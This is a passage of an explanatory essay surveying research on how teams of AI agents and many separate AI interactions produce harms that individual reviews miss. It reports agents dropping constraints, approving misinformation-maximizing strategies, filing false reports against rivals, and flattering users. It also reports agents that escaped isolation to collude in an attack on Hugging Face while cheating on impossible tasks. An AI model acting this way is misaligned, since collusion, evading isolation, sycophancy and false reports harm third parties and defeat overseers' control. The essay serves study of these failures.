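### How a team loses a constraint

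Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why the teams behaved differently. A manager who splits up a task has to describe each part, and the agents work from those descriptions. Constraints the manager left out tended to disappear. Agents with broad roles in the consultancy raised ethical concerns, while agents that prepared financial projections or searched the web did their part without raising any. The single agents saw the whole request and always discussed its ethics.

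In one run of the news task, the instructions were to keep misinformation below 5%. The single agent wrote a formula that lowered the rank of doubtful articles, and ended up with 20% misinformation and 2.7 million views. In the team, one agent wrote documentation that gave the limit as 20%, and another wrote code that ranked the articles most likely to be false at the top. The team ended up with 88% misinformation and 4.1 million views. The code would have made sense for moderators who wanted to check the worst articles first, so this may have been a misunderstanding between agents, a simple case of miscoordination, rather than a decision to sacrifice truth for views.

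In another run, which is harder to excuse as a misunderstanding, an agent devised a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced ranking method, but approved the strategy without pointing out the contradiction. Reviewers on the software team tended to run the existing tests and accept the work without comparing it with their own. Shen and colleagues suspect that having a reviewer can make matters worse, because each agent leaves the ethical questions to someone else.

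In the consultancy, some agents did object, but colleagues busy with their own tasks ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. A refusal therefore has much less effect in a team. Suppose a single agent refuses a certain request 40% of the time. If five such agents decide independently and the willing ones carry on without the others, the team turns down the request only when all five refuse, which happens about 1% of the time. Copies of one model would not decide independently, so the real drop would be smaller.

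Agents also tried to help each other. When one suggested something unethical, others added warnings instead of rejecting it. In the bank proposal, the objections ended up as a plan to document business reasons for the targeting, which would help the bank defend it to regulators.

Human groups have these problems too. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, takes an existing catalogue of failures from 1,642 runs of multi-agent systems and matches them almost perfectly to problems that organization theorists already knew from human organizations.

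### Does a better model make a better team?

Shen and colleagues repeated the tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, and the gap became much smaller in some of them. This could happen because the newer model is more cautious everywhere, or because it behaves better specifically in teams. They used a regression with an interaction term to separate these explanations. In simplified notation,

score = baseline + a × team + b × newer + c × team × newer

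Here "team" is 1 for a team and 0 for a single agent, and "newer" is 1 for Opus 4.5 and 0 for Opus 4.1. The number a is the gap between a team and a single agent with the older model, and b is how much a single agent's score changes with the newer one. The interaction term, c, applies only to teams that use the newer model, so it measures how much the gap changes. A model that is equally more cautious everywhere has a c of zero. A model that removes the gap has a c that cancels a. These are the results for ethics, with all scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

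| Setting | Gap with Opus 4.1 (a) | Change for single agents (b) | Change in the gap (c) | Gap with Opus 4.5 (a + c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | +0.066 | +0.438 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | +0.024 | +0.147 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | +0.213 | 0.000 | −0.142 |

In the consultancy and sepsis tasks, the gap almost closed. In the news task, single agents and teams both improved by 0.213, so the gap stayed the same. Shen and colleagues conclude that better training of the model can close the gap, but not reliably.

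The interaction term can mislead when scores are close to the top of the scale. With Opus 4.1, the consultancy's single agents averaged 5.75 out of 7 when they wrote a proposal and 6.86 when they refused, so they could not have gained more than 1.25 points. The teams scored almost three points lower and had far more room to improve. A model that was simply more cautious everywhere would therefore have raised the teams' scores more than the single agents', which would appear in the regression as a large c. The news task is the only one where single agents clearly had room to improve, and the gap persisted there. The teams did become much better behaved, but their improvement is weaker evidence than it seems that Opus 4.5 had learned something about working in teams.

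The averages also don't show that Opus 4.5 teams occasionally produced proposals with very low ethics scores in two scenarios, one about opening a car plant in Detroit and the other about election sentiment.

Claude Sonnet 4 showed a gap between teams and single agents similar to Opus 4.1's, but OpenAI's models mostly did not. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even as a single agent, so a team's score had little room to fall. Teams of GPT-5 Mini often failed to send correctly formatted emails and did worse than single agents on the business goals. OpenAI did not train its models on Claude's constitution, so the researchers also graded them against criteria from the Model Spec. On those criteria, teams and single agents differed in only some scenarios, such as the bank task, where the difference was 1.4 points.

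All of these models are now several generations old. The study shows that a team of aligned agents can be less aligned than a single agent, which is all Shen and colleagues claim, but it doesn't show how large the difference is for current models.

### Who speaks first

A team's result can also depend on the order in which its members work. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues tested this in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), using 5,760 invented loan applications that covered every combination of 12 names, five credit scores, four visa statuses, three incomes, four ages and two loan sizes. Four agents considered each application in turn, as a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. Each could read what the earlier ones had written, and the last made the decision. The researchers tried all 24 possible orders of the roles with two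 of Meta's Llama models.

With the smaller model, the share of approved loans ranged from 36.4% to 95.4% depending only on the order in which the agents spoke. With a model about 23 times as large, it ranged from 71.5% to 93.2%, although the paper's main text gives that range as only 14 percentage points. Approvals were lowest when the risk manager spoke first and highest when the data scientist did. The last agent made the decision, but the first agent's view influenced it by becoming part of the evidence that all the others considered.

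The researchers did not compare the decisions with a lender's actual policy, so they measured inconsistency rather than misalignment. But if a lender has one policy, approval rates of 36% and 95% for the same applications can't both match it.

A second design removed the effect of order by having the four agents make recommendations independently. Another copy of the model, acting as judge, then combined them. With this design, the smaller model approved 98.3% of applications, including about 95% of those with low credit scores. It treated different groups of applicants almost equally, but only because it approved nearly everyone regardless of risk. The larger model still took risk into account, approving about 75% of applicants with low credit scores and 90% of those with high ones.

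Bajaj and colleagues argue that the pattern of interaction determines safety, rather than model scale or alignment, which is a stronger claim than their results support. The larger model was much less sensitive to order and made a better judge, and the experiment did not vary alignment. They also report that agents based on large models agreed more than 99.9% of the time, and interpret this as later agents following earlier ones. The fact that changing the order changed the decisions is better evidence of influence, because copies of one model might agree that often without seeing each other's answers.

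Order and structure may matter less in other kinds of team. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of their consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents and hierarchical, flat, central-hub or random patterns of contact. The structure made little difference to the gap. This may be because the agents exchanged emails over several rounds, so no single agent's opinion always came first.

### Following the majority

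Agents can also influence each other when nobody has a special position. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave groups of agents a choice between two opinions, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels. At each step, the researchers picked one agent at random, showed it the current opinions of all the others and asked which opinion it supported. The agent had no memory of its earlier answers. They measured the state of the group as

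m = (supporters of A − supporters of B) / number of agents

so m is 1 if everyone supports A, −1 if everyone supports B and 0 if the group is evenly divided. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, nearly all the results fitted one formula for the chance that an agent chooses A:

P(m) = ½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. Here β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures the model's own bias, which is positive if the model favours A. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to point the same way as its neighbours and an outside field acts on them all.

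A large group settles where the average answer reproduces itself, which means that m = tanh[β(m + h)]. If agents follow the majority weakly or have a strong lean, only one stable solution exists, and the group ends up on the side that its members favour. But the group can also become stuck on the other side if β is greater than 1 and the lean is small enough:

|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

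where artanh is the inverse of tanh.

Suppose β is 2, so the limit on h is about 0.27. An agent with h = 0.1 chooses A 60% of the time when the group is evenly divided, but only 3% of the time when everyone else supports B. If most of the group starts by supporting B, the group settles at about 97% support for B, even though every member leans towards A. With h = 0.3, an agent still gives in to a unanimous majority 94% of the time, but the few that choose A make others more likely to choose it too, and the group drifts back to A.

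De Marzo and colleagues tested the formula by starting groups with 95% of agents on the side that the model did not favour. The formula correctly distinguished the opinion pairs on which groups stayed on that side from those on which they returned to the model's preferred side. With Google's Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the pairs met the condition for getting stuck, compared with about 30% with GPT-5 Mini. Gemma groups always recovered their preference for renewable energy. On whether to classify people by gender identity or biological sex, a group that started evenly split always moved towards gender identity, but a group that started with 90% supporting biological sex almost always stayed with that view.

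A small number of stubborn agents can switch a group from one answer to another. In the example with an h of 0.1, the theory implies that 15 agents that always answer B would be enough to switch a group of 50 from A to B, and the group would stay with B after they left. The number needed depends on the model and the question, and it was below 10% of the group in some of the cases De Marzo and colleagues studied.

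In this study, a group is "misaligned" when it departs from the opinion it would reach from an even start, rather than from anyone's instructions or values. One of the pairs is cats and dogs, where either preference is harmless. The experiment shows that agents' private answers do not determine what they will say in a group, but this would cause harm only if they conformed about something that mattered.

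De Marzo and colleagues conclude that aligning individual agents does not guarantee that the group will be aligned. This is true if the tests show each agent only the question. But P(m) describes the behaviour of one agent, and a tester could measure it by showing the agent made-up lists of colleagues' opinions. Tests of single agents can therefore predict what this kind of group will do, if the tester knows how its members will influence each other.

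Agents have also followed their peers in a real incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in. The agents realized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined partly because they expected it to help the group and partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Großmann quotes one agent that gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it".

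This was collusion, since the agents cooperated effectively at something their developer had not allowed. How much conformity contributed is less clear. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat before they found the message board, so they might have done something similar alone. The investigators had no comparison group of agents that knew about the attack but not that others had joined it.

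### Testing the team

The most direct remedy is to test teams as well as individual models. Shen and colleagues recommend this for anyone who deploys a team, and Bajaj and colleagues would also require developers to disclose how their agents interact and to show that the results hold when those interactions change. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo based on a 2026 workshop, calls for test environments in which agents interact with other systems, and for continuous monitoring after release.

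Testers would have to record the rules of interaction as carefully as the model and the prompt. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) reports that changing those rules in a small simulated market had large effects on the agents' behavior across four model families. A tester who does not vary the rules may wrongly attribute their effects to the model.

Testing every arrangement of a team quickly becomes impractical as roles are added. Four roles can work in 24 orders and eight can work in 40,320, even if the models and tasks stay the same. A company can reasonably test only the arrangement it plans to use and a sample of similar ones, as long as it repeats the tests when it rearranges the team.

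Companies can also design teams to avoid the failures that Shen and colleagues found. A manager agent could copy the client's constraints into every sub-task, and an agent that has read the whole brief could check the final product. A review step alone may not be enough, since the software team already had one. Shen and colleagues say, without giving figures, that simple fixes based on review did not close the gap.

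*Artificial Organisations* (2026) is more optimistic about review. It describes a system that gives agents separate duties and controls what information each can see, as companies do to prevent fraud. Across 474 small writing and curation projects, a verifier agent judged 52% of the documents it reviewed to be fabricated and sent them back for revision. This shows that the verifier was willing to reject work, but not that its judgements were correct. Even so, it contrasts clearly with Shen and colleagues' coders, who reviewed each other's work as well as doing their own and tended to approve it.

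### Rules and penalties among agents

Other researchers want groups of agents to have institutions like those of human societies. Truong, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* that safety researchers should evaluate the "model-in-institution", meaning a model together with the rules of the group it works in. They focus mainly on agents that share a limited resource, such as computing power or a public database. Each agent may gain by taking more than its share, as fishing crews do when they exhaust a lake. Current alignment training, which teaches a model to respond well to people, does not solve this problem.

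Truong and colleagues concentrate on sanctions, because rules have consequences only when someone enforces them. Punishment can use up resources and set off cycles of retaliation, so they do not simply call for more of it. They say agents need to be able to understand why a penalty was imposed, and the penalty should be proportionate, come from a legitimate source and be reversible, with a way to repair the damage. Their proposed tests would vary the resource, the group's membership and the enforcement method as well as the model. The paper is a research agenda and has no results yet.

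*Institutional AI* (2026) proposes a more formal version. Designers write down which states a system may be in, how it may move between them, what counts as evidence of a violation and what penalty follows. In this scheme, training gives a model its norms, and the written rules add penalties for violations. The rules constrain behaviour from outside, so they can apply to any model, however it was trained.

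Penalties for breaking rules can backfire. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) describes three simulations in which agents marketed products on social media, competed as chatbots or fished in a shared lake, and could report each other for breaking the rules. Half of the agents ran on models that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code. At first, any report immediately removed the accused agent. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the badly trained agents filed false reports against competitors, though nobody had trained them to do so, and the system removed well-behaved agents almost as fast as the others. In the fishing simulation, their reports were mostly accurate, probably because any agent that overfished also reduced its own catch.

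The best alternative tracked each agent's reliability and increased the penalty for repeated false reports. It removed about half as many well-behaved agents while catching the same share of misbehaving ones. These agents were competing, as systems with different owners often do, so they had a motive to lie that members of one team usually lack.

In Shen and colleagues' teams, agents raised honest concerns but nobody acted on them, so penalties for false reports would not help. A reporting rule for such a team would need to send each objection to someone who has to answer it, such as the human client or an agent with the authority to stop the proposal.

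## How many acceptable interactions add up to harm

People who use AI systems separately, and never meet, can together bring about a result that none of them wanted. The economist Alfred Kahn described the general problem in 1966, in *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*. A passenger railway served Ithaca, New York, in all weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could. The line lost money and closed in May 1959, which dismayed people who had been avoiding it. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) explains that travellers had decided only how to make each trip, while the railway had to decide whether to keep running at all. Kahn's point was that a hundred customers who each make a small choice would not necessarily have voted for the combined result.

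Kahn also proposed asking residents how much they would pledge each year to keep the railway available, and comparing that with what they spend on tickets. Suppose 10,000 residents each spend $10 a year and the line costs $200,000 a year to run. It takes in $100,000 and closes. If each resident would have pledged $30, the town has given up something worth $300,000 to save $200,000. If each would have pledged only $15, closing the line was the right decision, although nobody voted for it. An outcome that nobody chose can therefore be harmless or even good, and we can find out by asking whether people would have accepted the combined result.

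The ecologist William Odum applied Kahn's idea to nature in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1982). Between 1950 and 1970, almost half of the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared. Odum points out that nobody planned this. Owners converted hundreds of small tracts, one at a time, and no authority considered the whole coast. He thinks the public would probably have chosen to preserve the marshes, but this is a guess because nobody asked them. Unlike Ithaca's travellers in Kahn's case, who lost their own railway, an owner who filled in a marsh kept the profit and shared the damage with everyone on the coast.

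AI can cause both kinds of aggregate harm, in which many interactions that would each pass review add up to harm. The alignment target for that review is usually the user's instructions and the developer's published specification, and most of the harms below affect interests that this target leaves out.

### Cheap requests and busy offices

Appealing an official decision or commenting on a proposed rule used to take an evening's work. In *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue that public offices unintentionally relied on this effort to keep the number of requests within what their staff could read. Requests could overwhelm offices even before AI. After the 2020 US election, activists sent local election offices so many records requests that Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections to finding documents.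 A language model lets one person write any number of distinct, plausible requests, and the office often has a legal duty to process each one.

The researchers' main example is a citizen who generates thousands of comments on a proposed regulation. They say such risks would remain even if every model were aligned with its users' intentions and with human values. That claim seems too strong for their example. A company reviewing its product could notice one account writing thousands of comments, and a model that cared about other people's interests might well decline to help. The harder case is thousands of citizens who each write one sincere comment, because no single account or conversation looks unusual.

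*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) provides some evidence of how common this is. The study searched 12 countries for services under strain from requests that people had made with AI. From 2,288 candidate services, it kept 84 cases that had a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or another reputable source that blamed AI. Government officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84. Some German social courts, for example, attribute most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to claims written with AI.

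Requests had become more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, with both changes in 42. The German courts received some letters of more than 4,000 pages. The remedy depends on which change occurred, since a limit on the number of requests per person does not restrict their length.

Schmitz and colleagues do not claim to show how much of the increase AI caused. Requests to some of the services were already rising before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Officials also notice AI more easily in long letters than in short online forms, so the collected cases may reflect what officials can detect as much as where the strain is. Still, it would be odd for so many offices in different countries to make the same mistake independently. The strain has been moderate so far, and some earlier mass-comment campaigns caused more without AI.

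A reviewer could approve every one of these requests, as with the earlier court filings. To detect the harm, someone has to compare waiting times and staff hours before and after people began using AI. It would help to include similar services where AI is of little use, such as those that require an in-person appointment. If the backlog grows equally in both kinds of service, the cause is probably something other than AI, such as a budget cut.

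The same comparison should also count the people who gain. Suppose an office used to receive 800 claims a day and accepted 60% of them, or 480. With AI it receives 1,200 and accepts 55%, or 660. The office has 220 more unsuccessful claims to read each day, but 180 more people receive something they were entitled to. The effort of making a claim had kept those people away, and an office that measures only its backlog would count their claims as harm. In the German courts, Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that claimants had become more likely to win. If their chances have stayed the same, the number of successful claimants has risen as fast as the number of claims.

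The quickest remedy is to make requests difficult again. Governments have responded this way in 14 of the 84 cases. Japanese authorities, for instance, blocked some submissions to a public consultation by internet address, and Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. Fees and appointments especially deter poor people and those who struggle with paperwork, who are also the people a writing assistant helps most. Structured forms and digital identity checks have fewer of these drawbacks but can take years to build. In 21 cases governments have introduced their own AI tools, mostly for single steps such as summarizing comments. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that using a tool to sort requests also determines who gets heard, so its errors matter more than an ordinary clerk's.

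### A conference that changed its rules

Scientific conferences have a similar problem, and some publish better figures. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers in each of 2025 and 2026. For 2027, its public list has 1,665. The programme committee has 99 members, so the number of papers per member has risen from about 8 to 17. Each paper needs several readers.

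The committee had already limited each author to five papers, ended anonymity, made every submission public and required a video in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* predicted 1,200 to 1,600 papers, and perhaps many more without restrictions. The count of 1,665 was above that forecast despite the five-paper limit. The number under review may since have fallen, because a paper without a video by 16 November counted as withdrawn, according to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*.

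The video addresses a problem unrelated to volume, which is that AI tools now help people solve important open problems they don't understand. The resulting paper can be correct and significant, and a reviewer who judges only the paper should accept it. But a conference is also a place for researchers to learn from each other, and that doesn't work if speakers can't answer questions about their own results. The committee treats the rules as experiments and allows reviewers to use language models too.

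More papers may also mean more good research. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, observes that AI improves researchers' results as well as speeding up their work, and that papers written almost entirely by AI increasingly match those at major conferences. To find out what STOC has gained and lost, experts could grade a mixed sample of papers from 2026 and 2027 without knowing the year. If the share of strong papers has held steady, the conference has twice as much good work to choose from and needs more reviewers. If the share has halved, the conference has about as much good work as before, but reviewers have to search through twice as many papers to find it.

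Not all of the growth is due to AI, either. The machine-learning conference ICLR received 12,000 papers for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. ICLR says that much of the growth in its field came before AI tools could contribute seriously to research. It still introduced limits for 2027, including one aimed at papers that have no author qualified to review for the conference. Such papers made up about a fifth of submissions in 2026. The organizers rejected a quarter of them without full review, and the rest did about half as well as papers with an author on the programme committee, although many were excellent. The organizers admit that the limits may hold back junior researchers who have several good papers waiting, and may tempt established ones to put their names on work they didn't do.

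### Better stories that resemble each other

AI can also change a collection of texts without increasing its size. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Some wrote alone, and others could ask a language model for one idea or for up to five. Readers who didn't know which stories had used AI ideas rated those stories as more original and better written, and the less creative writers improved the most. But the stories written with AI ideas were also more similar to each other. Doshi and Hauser compared this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains but the public gets a narrower range of stories.

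A simple calculation shows how both findings can be true. If 100 writers each choose one of 50 possible plots at random, they will use about 43 different plots on average. If an assistant instead recommends one of the five best plots to each writer, every story may improve, but readers get five plots instead of 43. An editor who receives a single story can't see this loss, because it depends on what the other 99 writers sent in.

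The models that Doshi and Hauser's writers could use are long out of date, but *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that switching to another model would be of limited help. The researchers collected 26,000 real requests that have many good answers, and compared what different models wrote. A single model tended to repeat itself, and models from different companies often gave very similar answers. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most compared it to either a river or a weaver. Automated graders also agreed less well with people on questions where people's preferences differed. A developer who trains a model with such a grader could reduce variety without intending to.

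Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to training. Developers reward answers that people find helpful and safe, which removes unusual answers along with bad ones. Newer methods that reward correct reasoning may also make a model use fewer of the valid routes to a solution. The researchers accept that companies selling AI for scientific discovery have a reason to restore variety, but doubt that this will help in offices and regulated industries, where customers often prefer predictable answers.

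Whether convergence does harm depends on the task. A thousand patients who ask the same question about a drug should get the same correct answer, and variety there would mean that some of them were getting a worse one. Variety is valuable when people need to explore possibilities or when each text is supposed to carry separate information. In a public consultation, for example, officials treat many similar comments as evidence that many people reached the same view. A formula from survey statistics shows how much evidence they are really getting:

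effective number of opinions = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Here n is the number of comments and r is the average correlation between the opinions in them. If r is 0, then 1,000 comments are worth 1,000 independent opinions. If r is 0.05, they are worth about 20, and a million comments would be worth hardly more. Opinions have always been somewhat correlated, because people read the same newspapers. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think assistants could increase the correlation, since people consult them about many more things than they read about in any newspaper. Conversations are also private, so a rival can't publicly correct what an assistant tells someone.

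Similar wording doesn't prove that opinions have converged. People may decide for themselves and ask an assistant only to tidy the prose, so r stays low although the comments look alike. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to record what people think before and after using an assistant, and compare any change with that among people who wrote unaided. They should also record who took part. When an assistant helps a hesitant or less literate person comment, it adds an opinion that the consultation would otherwise have missed, and comparing the texts alone would not show this.

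### Slow influence on users

A chatbot could also change one person's opinion by an amount too small to notice in each conversation, but a large experiment suggests that many such conversations don't necessarily add up to a large change. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied 3,160 people with access to a chatbot that secretly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

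Small pushes need not accumulate, because their effects can fade. Suppose a chatbot shifts an opinion by half a point each week, and half of the total shift wears off before the next week. The total is then

shift next week = ½ × shift this week + ½

The shift approaches 1 point and stays there, however long the conversations continue. Adding up eight weekly pushes without any fading would give 4 points. If only 5% wore off each week, the shift would be about 3.4 points after eight weeks and would eventually approach 10. These numbers are invented, and fading is only one possible reason for the small effect. The subject may have come up too rarely, or arguments that have to stay hidden may be weak. Researchers could check for fading by measuring opinions several times during the experiment and again some weeks after it ends.

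The result also supports reviewing single outputs, because the strongest influence came from one conversation, and someone reading the transcript could have seen the persuasion. The same is true of a study that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite, in which 900 people each debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew their age, politics and similar details, the odds that they moved towards its view were more than 80% higher than with a human opponent. If a human opponent had a 50% chance of moving someone, GPT-4's chance would be about 64%.

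Slow influence may still matter, since a shift of one point could decide a close election if it carried over into votes. The experiment also tested a chatbot that argued against people, whereas commercial assistants are more likely to agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect that assistants with long memories could harden people's existing beliefs in this way. That would polarize a society, while the convergence of outputs would make people's views more alike, and the researchers say it is hard to predict which effect will be stronger. Both could occur at once if models give everyone similar answers to neutral questions but side with users who state a strong view.

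This kind of harm is hard to define and measure. Großmann notes that AI systems may change the preferences and values that people use to judge them. Someone whose views have drifted may sincerely approve of the conversations that moved them. Asking users whether they are satisfied is therefore not enough to tell whether they were harmed, and researchers need a record of what those users wanted before they started using the system.

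Dependence is another gradual change, and it can develop even if every answer is correct. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they have reason to. People stop checking when the answers are good, and serious errors may be too rare to make them start again. If someone checks 100 answers and finds them all correct, the rule for clean tests implies only that the error rate is probably below 3%. If they then stop checking and ask ten questions a day, a 3% error rate would mean about two undetected errors a week.

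Evidence from real conversations is limited. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, replace their own value judgements or lead them to act against their values. Fewer than one in a thousand were severe cases, though these were more common in conversations about relationships and other personal matters. They became more frequent over time, and users rated such conversations more highly than others. The researchers assessed the potential for harm in each conversation rather than following people over months, so the study can't show how much dependence builds up.

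A better test of dependence would assign some people to use an assistant for several months and others to work without one, then give both groups the same answers with a few errors planted in them. If the regular users caught fewer errors, they would have become worse at checking answers, which no review of their transcripts could reveal. The researchers would also have to count the time those users saved, because checking every answer from a system that is nearly always right wastes time and removes much of the benefit of using it.

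### Was each interaction really acceptable?

So far, an acceptable interaction has meant one that would pass review. Philosophers have asked whether acts that jointly do serious harm can each be innocent. The best-known case is from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each have one victim, and each raises that victim's pain in a thousand steps that are individually too small to feel. They then change their method, and each torturer presses a button that raises the pain of all thousand victims by one step. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

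Parfit thought these torturers still act wrongly. An act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if nobody can perceive its individual effect. Some AI-assisted requests resemble the torturers' individual acts. Suppose an overloaded office processes 1,000 filings in an eight-hour day, or one about every 29 seconds. While 1,200 filings arrive every day and the office handles them in order, one extra filing makes everyone behind it wait 29 seconds longer, which nobody would notice. But if the backlog lasts another 50 working days, that filing delays 60,000 later ones, adding a total of 60 working days of waiting.

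The comparison with torturers is limited. The torturers gain nothing that could justify the pain, and they know what they are doing together. A person who appeals against a wrongly refused benefit has a right to do so and does not know how long the queue is. Parfit's principle therefore gives a reason to consider the effect an appeal has in combination with others, but it does not settle whether the person should refrain from appealing.

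Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, tried to show that the ordinary consequences of a single act are enough to condemn it. Some acts have no effect except when they happen to trigger something large. A shop, for example, may order another crate of chickens only after selling a certain number, so most customers who buy a chicken cause no extra order and one causes a whole crate. Suppose likewise that every 1,000th filing triggers a harm of size 1,000, perhaps because the office then cancels a day of hearings. A person who doesn't know how many others have filed has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the filing that does it:

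expected harm of one filing = 1/1,000 × 1,000 = 1

The expected harm of each filing equals the total harm divided by the number of filings. If 1,000 filings cause a total harm of 1,000, each has an expected harm of 1. A filing that brings its sender a benefit of 5 is then worth making, and 1,000 of them produce benefits of 5,000 against a harm of 1,000. A filing that brings a benefit of only 0.2 is not worth making, and 1,000 of them produce benefits of 200 against the same harm. Where this calculation works, individually worthwhile acts cannot add up to a loss. A reviewer who passed the low-value filings made a mistake about each of them by leaving out its expected harm.

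The same reasoning applies to rare misuse. Großmann imagines a small group of hackers who would give up on an unfamiliar system without an AI model to explain its design, interpret its logs and help adapt some code. A reviewer could approve each answer. But if one such answer in a million enables an attack that causes a million units of harm, the expected harm is again 1 unit per answer. A developer can weigh that against what the other 999,999 people learn.

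Kagan's calculation assumes that every filing is equally likely to trigger the harm. When there is a single limit, that likelihood depends heavily on how close the total is to the limit. In the earlier example of a court that could process 1,000 filings a day and expected 900, suppose the harm of 1,000 occurs only when a day's total goes over the limit. If people file independently, the chance that one particular filing takes the total over is about 1 in 22,000, so its expected harm is about 0.05. If their assistants all remind them of the same deadlines, the daily total varies much more, and the chance rises to roughly 1 in 1,000. The same filing then has an expected harm of about 1.

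The expected harms of separate acts can also sum to zero when the harm they cause together is certain. Suppose a conference committee can discuss 1,000 papers properly and everyone knows that more than 1,600 will arrive. If the harm is simply that proper discussion has become impossible, no author can undo it by withdrawing a paper, yet the authors together caused it. In this case, only something like Parfit's principle, or a rule such as STOC's limit of five papers, gives an author a reason to hold back a paper.

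Another objection is that there may not always be a trigger. Kagan argued that even the harmless torturers must have one. If the victim feels fine at the start and terrible at the end, the victim's answer to "Do you feel worse than at the start?" must change at some step, so that step made a difference. Nefsky (2011) replied in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* that this does not follow, because "worse" can be vague in the way that "bald" is. Losing enough hairs makes a man bald, but there need not be a single hair whose loss does it. Similarly, the victim's answer has to change at some step, but that doesn't prove that the pain became worse at exactly that step.

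Whether Kagan or Nefsky is right may depend on the harm. A filing in a queue adds a definite 29 seconds to each later wait, so Kagan's approach of adding up small consequences works well. The narrowing of fiction is closer to Nefsky's case. Nobody could point to the story that made the collection dull, and a writer who avoided the assistant would not have made it noticeably more varied. For harms like that, assessing each interaction more carefully may never reveal the problem, because it may not exist in any single interaction.

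A company that makes an assistant is in a different position from its users, as the railway was from its passengers. In the earlier example, a court fell behind when an assistant brought it 400 extra filings a day. Suppose those filings all came from a button that files an appeal automatically. Each user can say that one more appeal hardly matters, but the company that added the button decided about all 400 together. It could have predicted the backlog from an estimate of how many people would press the button and the court's own figure for its spare capacity, without knowing which appeal would do the damage.

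## Assessing the whole AI ecosystem

The company with the appeal button could predict a backlog because it needed only two numbers, its own and the court's. Other effects can be seen only by comparing systems with different owners, and usually no single owner has the records to do this. A bank, for example, knows whom it turned down but not whether every other bank turned down the same people. The alignment target is also harder to choose at this level, because a system can do exactly what its owner wants while other people are harmed.

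### People whom every system fails

Suppose three firms each wrongly reject two of ten good candidates. If they all reject the same two, those two people get no offers. If no two firms reject the same person, everyone gets at least two offers. Every firm has an error rate of 20% in both cases, so auditing the firms one at a time would not reveal the difference.

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, use a similar example to introduce a measure of shared failure. They draw up a table with a row for each person and a column for each system, and mark every mistake. The share of rows in which every system failed is the observed rate. They compare it with the rate they would expect if the systems erred independently, which is the product of the systems' error rates:

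expected rate = e₁ × e₂ × … × eₖ

One of their 11 datasets consists of about 2,000 voice recordings. Commercial speech recognition services from Microsoft, IBM and Google got 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of them wrong. If the errors were independent, all three services would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%.

The observed rate was higher than the expected rate in all 11 datasets, but the ratio between them can mislead. On another set of recordings, the three services had error rates of 1.5%, 1.5% and 4.3%. All three failed on the same recording about 200 times as often as they would if their errors were independent, but this still affected only one recording in 500. A regulator would need to look at the rate as well as the ratio.

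Improving one system may do little for the people whom every system fails. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's sentiment analysis service corrected about 300 more mistakes than it introduced across 12,000 texts. It fixed 78 texts that its two rivals also got wrong, but it made new mistakes on 78 others that they got wrong. Amazon could truthfully report a better model, even though the number of texts that all three services failed had not changed. Across all the improvements that Toups and colleagues studied, 27% of the mistakes a service could have fixed were ones its rivals also made, but only about 10% of the actual improvement came from these.

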